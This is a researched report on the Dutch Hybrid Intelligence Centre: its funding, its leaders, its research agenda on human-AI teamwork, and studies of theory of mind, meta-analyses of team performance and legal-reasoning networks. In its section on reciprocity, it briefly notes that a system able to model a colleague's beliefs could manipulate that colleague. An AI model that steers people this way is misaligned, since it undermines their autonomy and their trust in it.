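# Frank van Harmelen and the principal investigators of the Hybrid Intelligence Centre

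## The centre, its shared agenda and who leads it

The Hybrid Intelligence Centre is a ten-year Dutch research programme on artificial intelligence (AI) that works with people instead of replacing them. The Dutch government funds it with about €20 million, and it is based on the campus of the Vrije Universiteit (VU) in Amsterdam. Frank van Harmelen, professor of AI at the VU, led the funding application and directed the centre from 2020. Catholijn Jonker, a professor at Delft University of Technology, has led it since July 2025.

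Members of the centre call their subject hybrid intelligence (HI), the combination of human and machine intelligence to extend human abilities and reach goals that neither could reach alone. The researchers who wrote the centre's founding agenda include van Harmelen, Jonker, the logician Rineke Verbrugge, the argumentation researcher Bart Verheij, the machine-learning researchers Zeynep Akata and Max Welling, and the linguist Piek Vossen. Koen Hindriks, who works on social robots, and Hayley Hung, who studies how machines can perceive social behaviour, also helped write it.

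### The grant and the consortium

The centre is funded through Gravitation, a Dutch education ministry scheme that pays groups of leading scientists at several universities for ten years of fundamental research. The research council NWO selects the winners. In the August 2019 round, it chose six programmes worth about €113 million in total, according to Delft Design for Values' *DDfV Researchers Co-Applicants in Two New NWO Gravitation Programmes* (2019).

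Reports of the centre's own share differ slightly. The University of Groningen (2019) listed it at €19.0 million on 30 August, and Leiden University's *Gravitation Grant for combining human and artificial intelligence* gives the same amount. A second Groningen notice from the same day, *Gravitation Grant for designing Hybrid Intelligence* (2019), rounds it to nearly €20 million. LinkedIn's *Catholijn Jonker* (2021) lists a much larger figure, €41.9 million, next to the €19 million subsidy. The larger figure is probably the full cost of the programme, including the universities' own contributions, but Jonker's entry doesn't explain it.

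Six universities took part from the start: the VU, the University of Amsterdam, Delft, Groningen, Leiden and Utrecht. The University of Twente's *Hybrid Intelligence* records that Twente joined as an associate partner in 2021. Later descriptions therefore count seven universities. Twente dates the programme 2019–2029, counting from the award, while Leiden University's *The Hybrid Intelligence Centre* gives 2020–2029, counting from the start of the work.

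Sources differ on how many doctoral students the centre has had. In April 2020 van Harmelen, in *The Quest for Hybrid Intelligence*, expected more than 50 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers over the ten years, alongside some 30 staff members. In September 2023 he spoke of around 80 doctoral students in *Frank van Harmelen*, an interview with the Dutch foundation Ammodo. The European Association for AI (EurAI) put the number at 75 in its *Distinguished Service Award 2025* (2025). His VU Amsterdam profile, *prof. dr. Frank van Harmelen*, lists only 50, with 30 in a first cohort and 20 in a second. That total fits the 2020 plan, so these may be the students the grant itself funds. The higher counts would then include students in the same research groups with other funding.

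### The case against replacement

Twenty-six members of the consortium published their programme in August 2020 in *Computer*, a magazine of the IEEE Computer Society. *A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence* (Akata, Balliet and colleagues, 2020) lists its authors alphabetically, so Akata's name coming first does not mean she led the work.

Their argument starts from the claim that people are bad at handling problems that societies face, such as pandemics, climate change and scarce resources, because they misjudge probabilities, think in the short term and look for evidence that confirms what they already believe. Machines could challenge that thinking, but the authors do not want machines to rule people or machine biases to replace human ones.

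They also point out that an AI system may match human experts in a very narrow range of tasks, and that its users may overestimate that range and deploy it where it is incompetent. Human experts have to be present to prevent this. People and machines also have complementary strengths. In 2020 machines were better at much of pattern recognition and optimisation. People were better at common sense, cooperating, adjusting halfway through a task and explaining what they were doing, and a system designed simply to replace them loses those strengths.

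The premise that people should not be ruled by machines is a value judgement, so no advance in technology refutes it. But the premise that AI is narrow described the systems of the time, and it has aged less well. Three years later, van Harmelen described to Ammodo how developers train a language model for one purpose and find that it also suits others nobody had planned. As AI becomes broader, the case for a human partner has to rest less on gaps in the machine's competence and more on who should decide and who answers for the result, or on measurements showing that teams of people and machines do better.

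The definition sets a strict standard for such measurements, since the team must achieve something that neither side could achieve alone. Not all of the authors' examples meet it. In one, a pharmaceutical researcher and a software assistant search databases and papers and discover within a day that a compound failed in earlier tests. Without the assistant this would have taken weeks, but the researcher could still have done it alone. The Groningen notice of 2019 set a lower standard, teams that perform better than people or computers separately, which is easier to test.

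### Four research challenges

The centre's shared agenda divides the work into four challenges, known as CARE: collaborative, adaptive, responsible and explainable AI. In his 2020 essay, van Harmelen derived all four from how human teams work. Colleagues keep track of what the others know, adjust when the team or the world changes, share certain values and explain their decisions to each other.

**Collaborative.** People who work together rely on theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe, want and intend. "She plans to go right" is a first-order judgement, and "she believes that I plan to go right" is a second-order one. Verbrugge's example, in the lecture abstract in KI 2025's *Keynote Speakers* (2025), is Alice's belief that Bob does not know she wrote a novel under a pseudonym. One question on the agenda is how to design a computational theory of mind that a system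 can use to plan its collaboration with people. Earlier work offers limited help because widely used planning systems cover only teams of software agents, whereas humans react differently to unexpected events and will not always take orders from a machine.

**Adaptive.** Preferences, tasks and team members change, so a hybrid system has to keep learning after deployment. This creates a safety risk, since a system that changes itself may change for the worse. It also makes it harder to trace why the system made a particular decision at a particular time. One research question is how to combine the adaptivity of machine learning with the precision of symbolic knowledge representation.

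Knowledge representation is the branch of AI that writes knowledge down as explicit statements and rules from which a computer can draw conclusions. A common form is the knowledge graph, which stores facts as nodes for things and labelled links for the relations between them. For example, a link labelled "treats" might connect "aspirin" to "headache". Machine learning instead finds patterns in large numbers of examples, without anyone writing the rules. Neuro-symbolic AI combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with explicit knowledge and rules. Researchers hope the rules will constrain the learning and make its results easier to inspect.

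**Responsible.** The agenda separates people's reasoning about AI systems, such as who is liable for damage, from the reasoning a system itself might do about laws and norms. The first raises the question of how to verify an agent's design and behaviour so as to prove its ethical "scope". Work on the second can build on rule-based programs that already apply tax and benefits law to facts a human user has interpreted, although the need to write down all the legal knowledge by hand has held these programs back. Moral norms are harder because they vary with the person and the situation. One approach is to let users tell the system their norms and values while it is running.

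**Explainable.** When people ask why something happened, they usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. They expect one or two causes, not the whole chain, and a good explainer considers what the listener already believes. The authors ask how a system can communicate explanations that improve the user's trust and lead to successful collaboration. Trust can rise without successful collaboration, because a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer also raises trust. In the studies they cite, explanations increased trust and also helped users judge correctly whether a decision was accurate. The second effect protects users from trusting wrong answers. The authors concede that much of the earlier research on users did not address whether an explanation was faithful to what the algorithm had done.

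### Beyond the human in the loop

In the usual "human in the loop" arrangement, a person supplies examples to a learning system, corrects its output or approves its decisions. Akata and colleagues want to go beyond this to reciprocity between people and computer agents. Each side should keep a model of the other's knowledge and goals, and either may take the initiative, ask for an explanation or adjust to the other. The machine would also watch for the person's limits, such as a short attention span or a preference for quick rewards, and offer support.

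Surgeons already use a camera that responds to spoken commands, such as an instruction to turn ten degrees to the right, van Harmelen told Ammodo. In a project on microsurgery, the researchers want to turn this convenient tool into a full member of the team that recognises by itself when the surgeon needs a closer view. To do that, the camera needs some understanding of the operation and of what the surgeon is trying to do at each moment.

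One scenario in the agenda is a robot dog that keeps a teenage leukaemia patient company in hospital. It answers simple questions about diet or the day's schedule and passes medical questions to a member of staff, whom it chooses by discipline, knowledge and rapport with the patient. It remembers which terms it has already explained, and it advises the specialists on the patient's state of mind. The robot therefore decides when to bring in a human, whereas a standard human-in-the-loop system fixes the human's place in advance.

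Reciprocity carries a risk of manipulation, which the authors treat only lightly. They want systems to use their knowledge of human social behaviour to influence people's cooperation for the better. The abstract of Verbrugge's lecture in KI 2025 lists manipulation among the uses of theory of mind, along with understanding and prediction. A machine that can tell what a colleague believes is also better able to steer that colleague. This ties the collaborative challenge closely to the responsible one, and a system could do well on the first while failing the second.

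The paper by Akata and colleagues, which set out the agenda, has been cited 347 times, according to Scopus. The centre also started a conference series, Hybrid Human-Artificial Intelligence (HHAI), which was first held in Amsterdam in 2022. Munich and Malmö hosted the next two conferences, and Pisa was to host the fourth, according to VU Amsterdam's *How can we collaborate better with artificial intelligence?*. The fifth took place in Brussels in July 2026, as announced in HHAI-KEML's *HHAI Workshop 2026* (2026).

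### Who holds which role

A principal investigator is a senior researcher who leads part of a funded programme, but sources on this centre use the term loosely. Amsterdam Data Science's launch notice, *Hybrid Intelligence Centre Launched*, lists six. The University of Groningen's list also names six formal applicants: van Harmelen as main applicant, with Jonker, Verbrugge, Vossen, Welling and Maarten de Rijke of the University of Amsterdam. Nobody on that list is from Utrecht, although VU Amsterdam's *Hybrid Intelligence* includes Utrecht among the co-applicants' universities.

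Akata, Verheij, Hindriks and Hung were not formal applicants, but they belong to the wider group of 26 who wrote the agenda a year later. So does Holger Hoos, a machine-learning professor whom Leiden University named as a participant in 2019. Co-writing the agenda therefore does not show that someone held the grant. The posts below are as of August 2020 unless another year is given.

| Name | Post | Field | Role in the centre |
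|---|---|---|---|
| Frank van Harmelen | Professor, VU Amsterdam (also in 2026) | Knowledge representation, neuro-symbolic AI | Main applicant; director from 2020 |
| Catholijn Jonker | Professor, TU Delft and Leiden; since July 2025 also VU Amsterdam | Negotiation, interactive intelligence | Co-applicant; leader since July 2025 |
| Rineke Verbrugge | Professor, Groningen | Logic and cognition | Co-applicant |
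| Max Welling | Professor, University of Amsterdam | Machine learning | Co-applicant |
| Piek Vossen | Professor, VU Amsterdam | Computational study of word meaning | Co-applicant |
| Bart Verheij | Professor, Groningen | AI and argumentation | Author of the agenda |
| Zeynep Akata | Professor, Tübingen; also affiliated with the University of Amsterdam | Explainable machine learning | Author of the agenda |
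| Koen Hindriks | Professor, VU Amsterdam | Social AI and robots | Author of the agenda |
| Hayley Hung | Associate professor, TU Delft | Machine perception of social behaviour | Author of the agenda |

Van Harmelen led the centre for its first five years, and many web pages still present him as its head. Jonker was vice-coordinator in 2021. In July 2025 van Harmelen's research group at VU Amsterdam announced that she was joining the university one day a week to lead the centre, and two months later FedCSIS's *Jonker, Catholijn* (2025), a conference biography, introduced her as its coordinator. The group's news up to October 2026 reports no further change. Van Harmelen's profile still lists him as principal investigator of the grant, and in March 2026 he gave a keynote lecture in Marbella on the design of neuro-symbolic systems.

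## Frank van Harmelen, from machine-readable knowledge to human-machine teams

For most of his career, Frank van Harmelen has worked on writing knowledge down so that computers can reason with it. He helped design OWL, the standard language for describing concepts on the web. Later he turned to combining such knowledge with machine learning, and then to teams of people and machines. Since 2020 he has argued publicly that AI should support people instead of replacing them. His forecast about radiologists has proved more accurate than the assumption behind it, that a person and a machine together will outperform either alone.

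### From expert systems to the semantic web

Van Harmelen did his doctorate at the University of Edinburgh on meta-level reasoning and proof planning, according to his biography on the Hybrid Society podcast's website. A program that proves theorems can apply many rules at each step, and most of them don't lead to a proof. Meta-level reasoning adds a second set of rules for choosing which rule to try next. In proof planning, the program sketches the whole proof before it fills in the steps.

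Back in the Netherlands, he worked on expert systems, programs that support specialists such as doctors. He told Ammodo that in the 1980s developers wrote thousands of decision rules for these systems by hand, often with direct input from the experts. He contributed to CommonKADS, a method for building expert systems. Its library listed recurring problems, each with a template for solving it.

From 2000 he worked on the semantic web, an effort to publish data on the web in a form that computers can interpret. Its basic format, RDF, stores facts as a knowledge graph. Van Harmelen co-designed Sesame, a widely used program for storing and querying RDF facts, and helped develop OWL.

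In October 2025 he received the Distinguished Service Award of the European Association for AI (EurAI). EurAI cited OWL as a global standard, but the award is mainly for service to the field. He had been programme chair of the association's 2002 conference and chair of its 2016 conference, and had sat on government committees. He is the first Dutch recipient, and only ten people had received the award since it began in 2012.

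### How OWL derives a new fact

In computer science, an ontology is a formal description of the kinds of things in a subject and the relations between them. OWL, the Web Ontology Language, is precise enough for a program called a reasoner to work out what follows from an ontology. Suppose a hospital enters three statements:

1. Metformin is a medicine.
2. Metformin treats type 2 diabetes.
3. A "type 2 medicine" is any medicine that treats type 2 diabetes.

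The third statement is a definition, written in logical notation as Type2Medicine ≡ Medicine ⊓ ∃treats.{type2diabetes}, where ≡ means "is the same as" and ⊓ means "and". The reasoner finds that metformin meets both conditions and derives the new fact that it is a type 2 medicine.

The definition also works in reverse. If a pharmacist enters another drug as a type 2 medicine, the reasoner infers that the drug treats type 2 diabetes. If the ontology also includes the rule that no medicine is a food, and someone enters metformin as a food, the reasoner reports a contradiction.

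OWL treats missing information as unknown instead of false. If nobody has recorded that a drug treats diabetes, an OWL reasoner does not conclude that the drug doesn't treat it. This suits the web, where no single source is complete. But someone still has to write the statements, and if they are wrong, the conclusions that follow logically from them can be wrong too.

### Design patterns for learning and reasoning

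By 2019 van Harmelen was trying to bring order to research that combines this kind of reasoning with machine learning. With his VU colleague Annette ten Teije, he proposed a set of design patterns, which are reusable diagrams of how the parts of a system fit together. The patterns carried over an idea from CommonKADS, whose library had also matched common problems with diagrams of known solutions.

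*A Boxology of Design Patterns for Hybrid Learning and Reasoning Systems* (van Harmelen and ten Teije, 2019) starts from the weaknesses of learning systems and symbolic systems. Learning systems need very large training sets, often fail on slightly different tasks, cannot easily explain their results and make no use of what people already know. Symbolic systems handle exceptions and noisy data badly. They also rely on experts to supply their knowledge, which is expensive, and the number of possible reasoning steps can become unmanageably large.

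The two families also perform opposite tasks. Deduction starts from a general theory T and derives a specific conclusion φ, written T ⊢ φ. Induction starts from observations φ₁ to φₙ and looks for a theory T from which all of them follow. In the hospital example, the OWL reasoner has the definition of a type 2 medicine and applies it to metformin. A learning system would be given many drugs, some labelled as type 2 medicines, and would have to infer the definition from these examples.

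In the diagrams, "KR" (knowledge representation) stands for a component that deduces and "ML" (machine learning) for one that learns. "Sym" marks symbolic input or output, such as a knowledge graph, and "data" marks raw material such as images or text.

| Pattern | Example |
|---|---|
| sym → KR → sym | A reasoner derives new facts from stated ones, as with OWL |
| data → ML → sym | A program learns an ontology from text |
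| sym → ML → data → ML → sym | A program turns a knowledge graph into numbers and predicts its missing links |
| data → ML → sym → KR → sym | AlphaGo learns to judge positions in the board game Go, and a classical search uses those judgements to choose a move |

AlphaGo, built by Google DeepMind, was popularly seen as a pure learning system, but the diagram shows that it is not. However, van Harmelen and ten Teije draw the same chain for systems in which a reasoner explains what a learner has found. The notation therefore shows how the parts connect but not the purpose of combining them.

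The two authors claim that their patterns cover every design in the literature, and they checked this against more than 50 papers. That is a lenient test if the patterns came from the same literature. *Modular Design Patterns for Hybrid Learning and Reasoning Systems* (van Bekkum et al., 2021), a follow-up that van Harmelen co-wrote, extended the set to more than 15 patterns with a shared vocabulary. Use by other researchers is better evidence than the authors' own check. *Enhancing Medical Learning and Reasoning Systems* (2024) applied the extended set to medical AI, choosing it over rival schemes because its taxonomy was more detailed.

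The technical side of van Harmelen's programme looks strong in 2026. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) consider symbolic methods already central to the most advanced models, which use theorem provers and proof checkers both during training and in use.

They also describe a problem that the diagrams do not show. Suppose a self-driving system must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. It may learn to classify pedestrians as red lights, since it correctly decides to stop either way. If engineers reuse it in an ambulance, which may cross red lights, the error becomes dangerous. The faulty system and the correct one look identical in van Harmelen's notation because "sym" indicates only that the output is a symbol, without specifying its meaning.

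He has pointed to this gap himself, at least in the title of a 2024 online talk, "neuro-symbol ≠ neuro-semantic". His March 2026 keynote was called "Loosely Coupled Architectures for Neuro-symbolic Systems", according to the news page of his group at VU Amsterdam.

### The case he has made in public

Van Harmelen began his April 2020 essay with forecasts that he considered wildly overoptimistic. In late 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would soon read images better. The Guardian had predicted in 2015 that its readers would be permanent backseat drivers from 2020. Van Harmelen objected to the assumption in such forecasts that AI is meant to replace people. He called this socially unattractive and scientifically weak, because human and artificial intelligence will probably differ as much as the flight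 of birds and aeroplanes.

The comparison doesn't fully support his conclusion. Aeroplanes fly differently from birds, and they carry far more without any help from birds. A team is worthwhile only if each side gets right some of what the other gets wrong, and the team can tell which side to believe. Van Harmelen came closer to this argument in his keynote slides from the same year. He pointed out that software trained on scans from one manufacturer's machine generalises poorly, and that it lacks knowledge of the context and purpose of its task. A person with that knowledge could catch the software's errors.

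Later developments have weakened his driving example more than his other one. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020 and has since expanded to other American cities.

In September 2023 he told Ammodo that the idea that machine intelligence would eventually equal human intelligence was outdated. He said radiologists would not soon lose their jobs to computers but would have to work with systems that suggest diagnoses. He credited computers with perfect memory, impartiality and skill at finding patterns, and people with empathy and a sense of context. Later in the interview he weakened his point about impartiality by warning that ChatGPT can reproduce discrimination in its training data. He also said he had stopped predicting the future because he had not foreseen ChatGPT.

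By May 2025 the centre had been running for five years. In an interview excerpted in VU Amsterdam's *Frank van Harmelen in the Knowledge Graph Insights podcast* (2025), van Harmelen said that responsibility had probably been the hardest of the four CARE challenges. It had been "quite elusive" to make a shared set of norms for a team's behaviour "computationally concrete". He saw progress on the other three. He still called responsible AI a strength of Europe, in contrast to an American debate dominated by large companies and a Chinese one dominated by central government.

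He went further in an interview with VU Amsterdam from the first half of 2025. He said that American ethics teams had been disbanded and that China's work was hard for outsiders to judge, which gave Europe "a great opportunity to take the lead". But his own centre had found progress hardest in this area. Europe can lead in setting rules without solving the technical problem, but someone would still have to translate those rules into software.

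Van Harmelen also co-hosts *Hybrid Society*, a podcast about the politics and ethics of AI, with Catholijn Jonker and the presenter Joshiya Mitsunaga. It had released seven episodes by March 2026, most of them focused on a researcher's work. Van Harmelen took part in the episodes on AI in court (November 2025) and classroom robots (December 2025), and Jonker took part in the other five.

### Diabetes advice and the surgeon's camera

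Two of van Harmelen's favourite examples are medical. Most apps for people with diabetes try to change the patient's behaviour, for instance by recommending exercise or meal times. He wants a system that also involves the family doctor, nurses, specialists and pharmacists without adding to their work. It could, for example, explain a professional's advice more clearly to the patient.

His 2020 slides listed a similar idea, managing care between patients, family and professionals, as a possible application. By 2025 he was telling VU Amsterdam that the diabetes adviser was one of the team's applications, but he spoke of what such systems "can" and "could" do and gave no results from patients.

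The second example is the microsurgery camera, which in 2023 followed spoken commands and was meant to become a full member of the team. In 2025 he said the team was working with microsurgeons at Erasmus University Medical Center in Rotterdam, who wanted to control the camera with AI that understands medical language. This more modest aim suggests that the camera was still a tool that follows instructions.

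### Radiologists ten years after the forecast

Hinton had given radiologists five years, or ten at most. Over the decade the number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10%, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (2026). Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, and there were 7,469 open job postings in May 2026. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, a figure Gans quotes in *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016*. Hinton said in 2025 that he had meant only image analysis and that radiologists would work with AI, which is close to what van Harmelen had told Ammodo.

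A lack of capable software does not explain this. In 2017 a model called CheXNet detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. By early 2026 the US regulator had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, and Knowable Magazine reports that three-quarters of them were for radiology.

Quiroz-Gutierrez gives several other reasons. Radiologists' caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI made scans cheaper and faster. Radiologists also advise other doctors and carry out procedures. And the American public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading.

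These figures confirm van Harmelen's forecast but not his reason for it, because the payment rule would keep radiologists employed even if they added nothing to the machine's reading. Where the rules are different, software has begun to do some readings alone. According to Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, the company Vara obtained European certification in September 2026, limited to normal results, for a system that reports breast screens in 32 countries with no direct review by a radiologist.

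Working with AI also creates new errors. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45%. Accuracy also fell among more experienced radiologists, though by less.

O'Donnell and Jones (2026) raise a slower problem in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*. They suggest that AI may be absorbing the routine work on which beginners used to learn. They offer little direct evidence, and they have an interest in the argument because they run training programmes for health workers. But if they are right, hospitals will eventually run short of the experts who are supposed to correct the AI's mistakes.

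### Do human-AI teams beat the better partner?

The radiologist Curtis Langlotz gave Knowable Magazine a hypothetical example of what a team could gain. Software finds 95% of the nodules on a lung scan and a radiologist finds 90%. If their misses are unrelated, they will both miss only 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%, so together they could find 99.5%. To reach that figure, the radiologist would have to accept every correct finding by the software. In experiments, people usually fall well short of this.

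The best-known evidence comes from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*. They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The researchers compared the team with whichever partner did better alone:

g = (team's average score − better partner's average score) / standard deviation

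This measure, Hedges' g, also includes a small correction for sample size. The result was −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07, so on average the team did slightly worse than its better member. Teams did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64).

The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the team beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people classified birds with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73% and the team with 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the team 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the machine.

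The experiments used the AI of their time, so the same three researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026). AI agents searched for the studies and extracted the numbers, and the October 2026 version covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. Teams again did better than people working alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better partner working alone (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 results because few experiments had tested the AI alone. The researchers' own checks of the agents' work were also small. Even so, the two analyses found the same pattern in almost entirely separate sets of studies.

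Defenders of human-AI teams reply that most experiments test badly designed teams. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 study. A typical experiment gave people one session, no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included such feedback.

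When people received explanations from the AI but no feedback, teams did worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.31). When they received both, the estimate was positive (g = 0.3), but its interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. No experiment had deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the result.

Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026) make a broader version of the reply in *Addressing the Synergy Gap*. They want designers to consider matters such as the time available for a decision, who takes the initiative and whether people keep their skills. They offer a design framework but no new test of it.

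Dividing the work between people and AI may matter more. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 study, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. In the 2026 analysis, teams did better when people and AI handled separate parts of a task, though this too is a correlation.

Van Harmelen's own examples fall on different sides of this distinction. A radiologist who receives suggestions from an AI system works in the arrangement with the weaker results. In microsurgery, the camera would manage the view while the surgeon operates, so each has a separate job. The 2024 study also excluded tasks that neither partner can do alone, yet the centre defines hybrid intelligence by such goals. The strictest version of his claim is therefore largely untested.

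### Who forms the hypothesis?

Van Harmelen also wants people and AI to work together in science. In the 2025 interview with VU Amsterdam, he divided research into stages, from reading the literature to writing up the results. He said AI was already quite good at reviewing literature and analysing data but still couldn't formulate new hypotheses or design new experiments, although "perhaps that will be possible in the future".

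Researchers in his group were already working on the first of these gaps. In October 2025, a doctoral student there defended a thesis on methods for predicting new hypotheses from existing scientific work.

The *AutoAnalysis* project of 2026 shows how far AI has come in the stages of research where he already considered it strong. Its agents screened 15,495 records, selected 2,403 papers to read in full and kept 420. But Vaccaro and colleagues had fixed the search strategy, selection criteria and main analyses before the agents began. The project therefore tested AI on reviewing and analysing research, not on forming hypotheses or designing experiments.

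If AI takes over more of these stages, keeping a human partner at every one could make the research worse. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that people may interfere in tasks that AI already does better and fail to step in when the AI meets an unfamiliar case.

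## Reasoning, learning and explanation in the work of Verbrugge, Verheij, Akata and Welling

A person and an AI system that work together have to anticipate each other, and the person also has to judge whether the system's answers rest on good reasons. Rineke Verbrugge has measured how much such anticipation helps. Bart Verheij tests whether systems that answer correctly also reason correctly, and Zeynep Akata builds systems that explain their answers. Max Welling works on the learning methods behind such systems and has argued publicly about how much human knowledge those methods should contain.

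### How far ahead it pays to think

Verbrugge, a Groningen logician who trained as a mathematician, has tied her research to the centre's theme from the start. In her keynote lecture *Testing and Training Theory of Mind for Hybrid Human-Agent Environments* (Verbrugge, 2020), she argued that artificial agents must take people's perspective to compete, negotiate or work with them. Agents therefore also need a model of what people think about others.

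Her best-known evidence is older than the centre. With her Groningen colleagues, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, simulated software players that differed in their order of theory of mind. Rock-paper-scissors shows what the orders mean. Suppose Alice has mostly played paper against Bob:

| Player | Reasoning | Move |
|---|---|---|
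| Bob, zero-order | Alice will play paper again | Scissors |
| Alice, first-order | Bob expects paper, so he will play scissors | Rock |
| Bob, second-order | Alice expects scissors, so she will play rock | Paper |

The simulated players do not know which order their opponent uses. Each one makes a prediction at every order it is capable of and attaches a confidence, c, to the predictions above order zero. In one worked example, a first-order player looks at past moves and gives its opponent a 50% chance of playing rock, 30% paper and 20% scissors. On that basis its best move is paper. But when it works out what it would do in the opponent's place, it predicts that the opponent will play paper. With c = 0.9, it combines the two:

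new probability of paper = (1 − 0.9) × 0.3 + 0.9 = 0.93

Rock falls to 5% and scissors to 2%, so the player switches from paper to scissors. If the prediction is right, c rises to (1 − λ)c + λ, and if it is wrong, c falls to (1 − λ)c. The learning speed λ, between 0 and 1, sets how heavily the latest round counts.

The players competed in four games. The first three were ordinary rock-paper-scissors, a version with five moves in which each move loses to exactly one other, and "rock-paper-scissors-lizard-Spock", in which each move loses to two others. In the fourth, Limited Bidding, both players hold tokens numbered 1 to 5 and play one per round. The higher token wins the round, and nobody can use a token twice. A player who chooses at random breaks even on average, so a player can only do better by exploiting an opponent's predictability.

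The gain from each extra order was clear at first and then faded:

| Match | Rock-paper-scissors | Limited Bidding |
|---|---|---|
| First-order against zero-order | Wins on average if λ is above 0.1 | Wins on average if λ is above 0.08 |
| Second-order against first-order | Wins, by slightly less | Wins on average if λ is above 0.12 |
| Third-order against second-order | Small gain; can lose to a slow learner | Barely wins |
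| Fourth-order against third-order | No gain; the faster learner wins | No gain; mostly ties |

The advantage also levelled off in the game with five possible moves, which counts against the researchers' earlier suspicion that three moves left too little room for deeper reasoning. Their explanation is that a second-order player cannot model a third-order one. When its predictions fail, it loses confidence in them and returns to zero-order play, then recovers and fails again. These changes make it hard to predict, even for a third-order opponent.

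Theory of mind also helped less in the lizard-Spock game, where a player often has two equally good replies and is harder to predict. In simple games such as rock-paper-scissors, players seemed to benefit more from remembering an opponent's past behaviour than from modelling the opponent's mind. In Limited Bidding, theory of mind gave benefits that memory did not.

Van Harmelen has described Groningen experiments with games in which the researchers set how much information the computer has about its opponent or teammate. The more it has, he told VU Amsterdam, the better it plays. If he had this line of work in mind, he left out that the improvement levels off. This matters for system design, because it may be worth building a machine that models what a colleague believes about the machine's plans, but probably not one that adds two further layers of such modelling, at least for contests like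 these.

### Negotiating with people

In *Savvy software agents can encourage the use of second-order theory of mind*, de Weerd, Broers and Verbrugge (2015) studied how people, rather than other programs, react to software that reasons about them. They had 27 Groningen students negotiate with software in a board game called Colored Trails. Each player has four patterned chips and a secret goal on a board of 25 tiles. To step onto a tile, a player hands in a chip with the same pattern. The two sides take turns proposing trades, up to six in all. Because they may need different chips, a trade can help both.

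Each student played eight games against software of each order from zero to two, without being told that the orders differed. Zero-order and first-order software made offers it predicted the student would accept. Second-order software chose offers that revealed as much as possible about its own goal, so that the student could propose a workable trade. A separate program estimated which order of reasoning the students' offers most resembled.

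Students' offers looked significantly more like second-order reasoning when the software used second-order reasoning (p < 0.001). Their resemblance to lower-order reasoning did not change significantly. Deals with second-order software also tended to come closer to the point where neither side can gain without the other losing, although no student reached that point over a full set of eight games.

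This is encouraging for the centre's idea of partners who adapt to each other, because earlier experiments had found that people need many rounds before they reason this deeply about an opponent. But the program infers reasoning from offers alone, so a student who copied the software's style of bidding might look like a second-order thinker. De Weerd and colleagues suggest using such software to train negotiators. That would be a better test, because a trained person should keep the skill when facing someone new.

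De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij used Colored Trails again in a later simulation study, *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (2022). They found that theory of mind helped little when the setting was highly predictable. It helped more when the setting kept changing, because players without it could no longer rely on past experience. This fits the earlier finding about memory and suggests that theory of mind will matter more in a hospital ward than in rock-paper-scissors. Verbrugge has continued this work in the centre's own conference series, where she co-wrote a 2024 paper on common ground as a "mental shortcut" between agents. *Towards properly implementing Theory of Mind in AI systems* (2025) cites that paper.

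### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Verheij studies argumentation, especially how lawyers and judges argue from rules and evidence. He has been active in the centre's research and has helped explain it to the public. His most instructive study for hybrid intelligence is about whether a neural network that learns from legal decisions also learns the law behind them.

Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, took a rule from the Dutch civil code on wrongful acts, or torts. Someone must repair damage if five conditions all hold:

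- There is damage.
- The act caused it.
- The act was unlawful.
- The act is imputable to the person, whether through fault, by law or by common opinion.
- If the act broke a statutory duty, that duty was meant to prevent this kind of damage.

The researchers wrote the rule in logic with ten yes/no features, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible cases. There is a duty to repair in 112 of them. Because the researchers had generated the cases from the rule, they knew the correct reason for every answer, which is rarely possible with real court records.

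They trained small neural networks on 500 cases, half with a duty to repair and half without. These covered about 35% of the possible cases. On an ordinary test the networks were right 98 to 99% of the time. The researchers then built separate tests for single conditions, much as programmers test one part of a program at a time. In the imputability test, all the other conditions held, so the answer depended only on whether the act was imputable. The act was imputable in 112 of the test's 128 cases and not in the other 16.

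The networks got the imputable cases right, but when the act was not imputable to the person, they still imposed a duty to repair 87.5% of the time. That figure is hard to reconcile with the 91 to 94% accuracy that Steging and colleagues report for the same test. Such accuracy would imply errors in about half to three-quarters of the non-imputable cases. Either way, the networks had largely failed to learn that the act must be imputable. This was hard to see from their overall score because a program that always answered "yes" would get 87.5% on this test.

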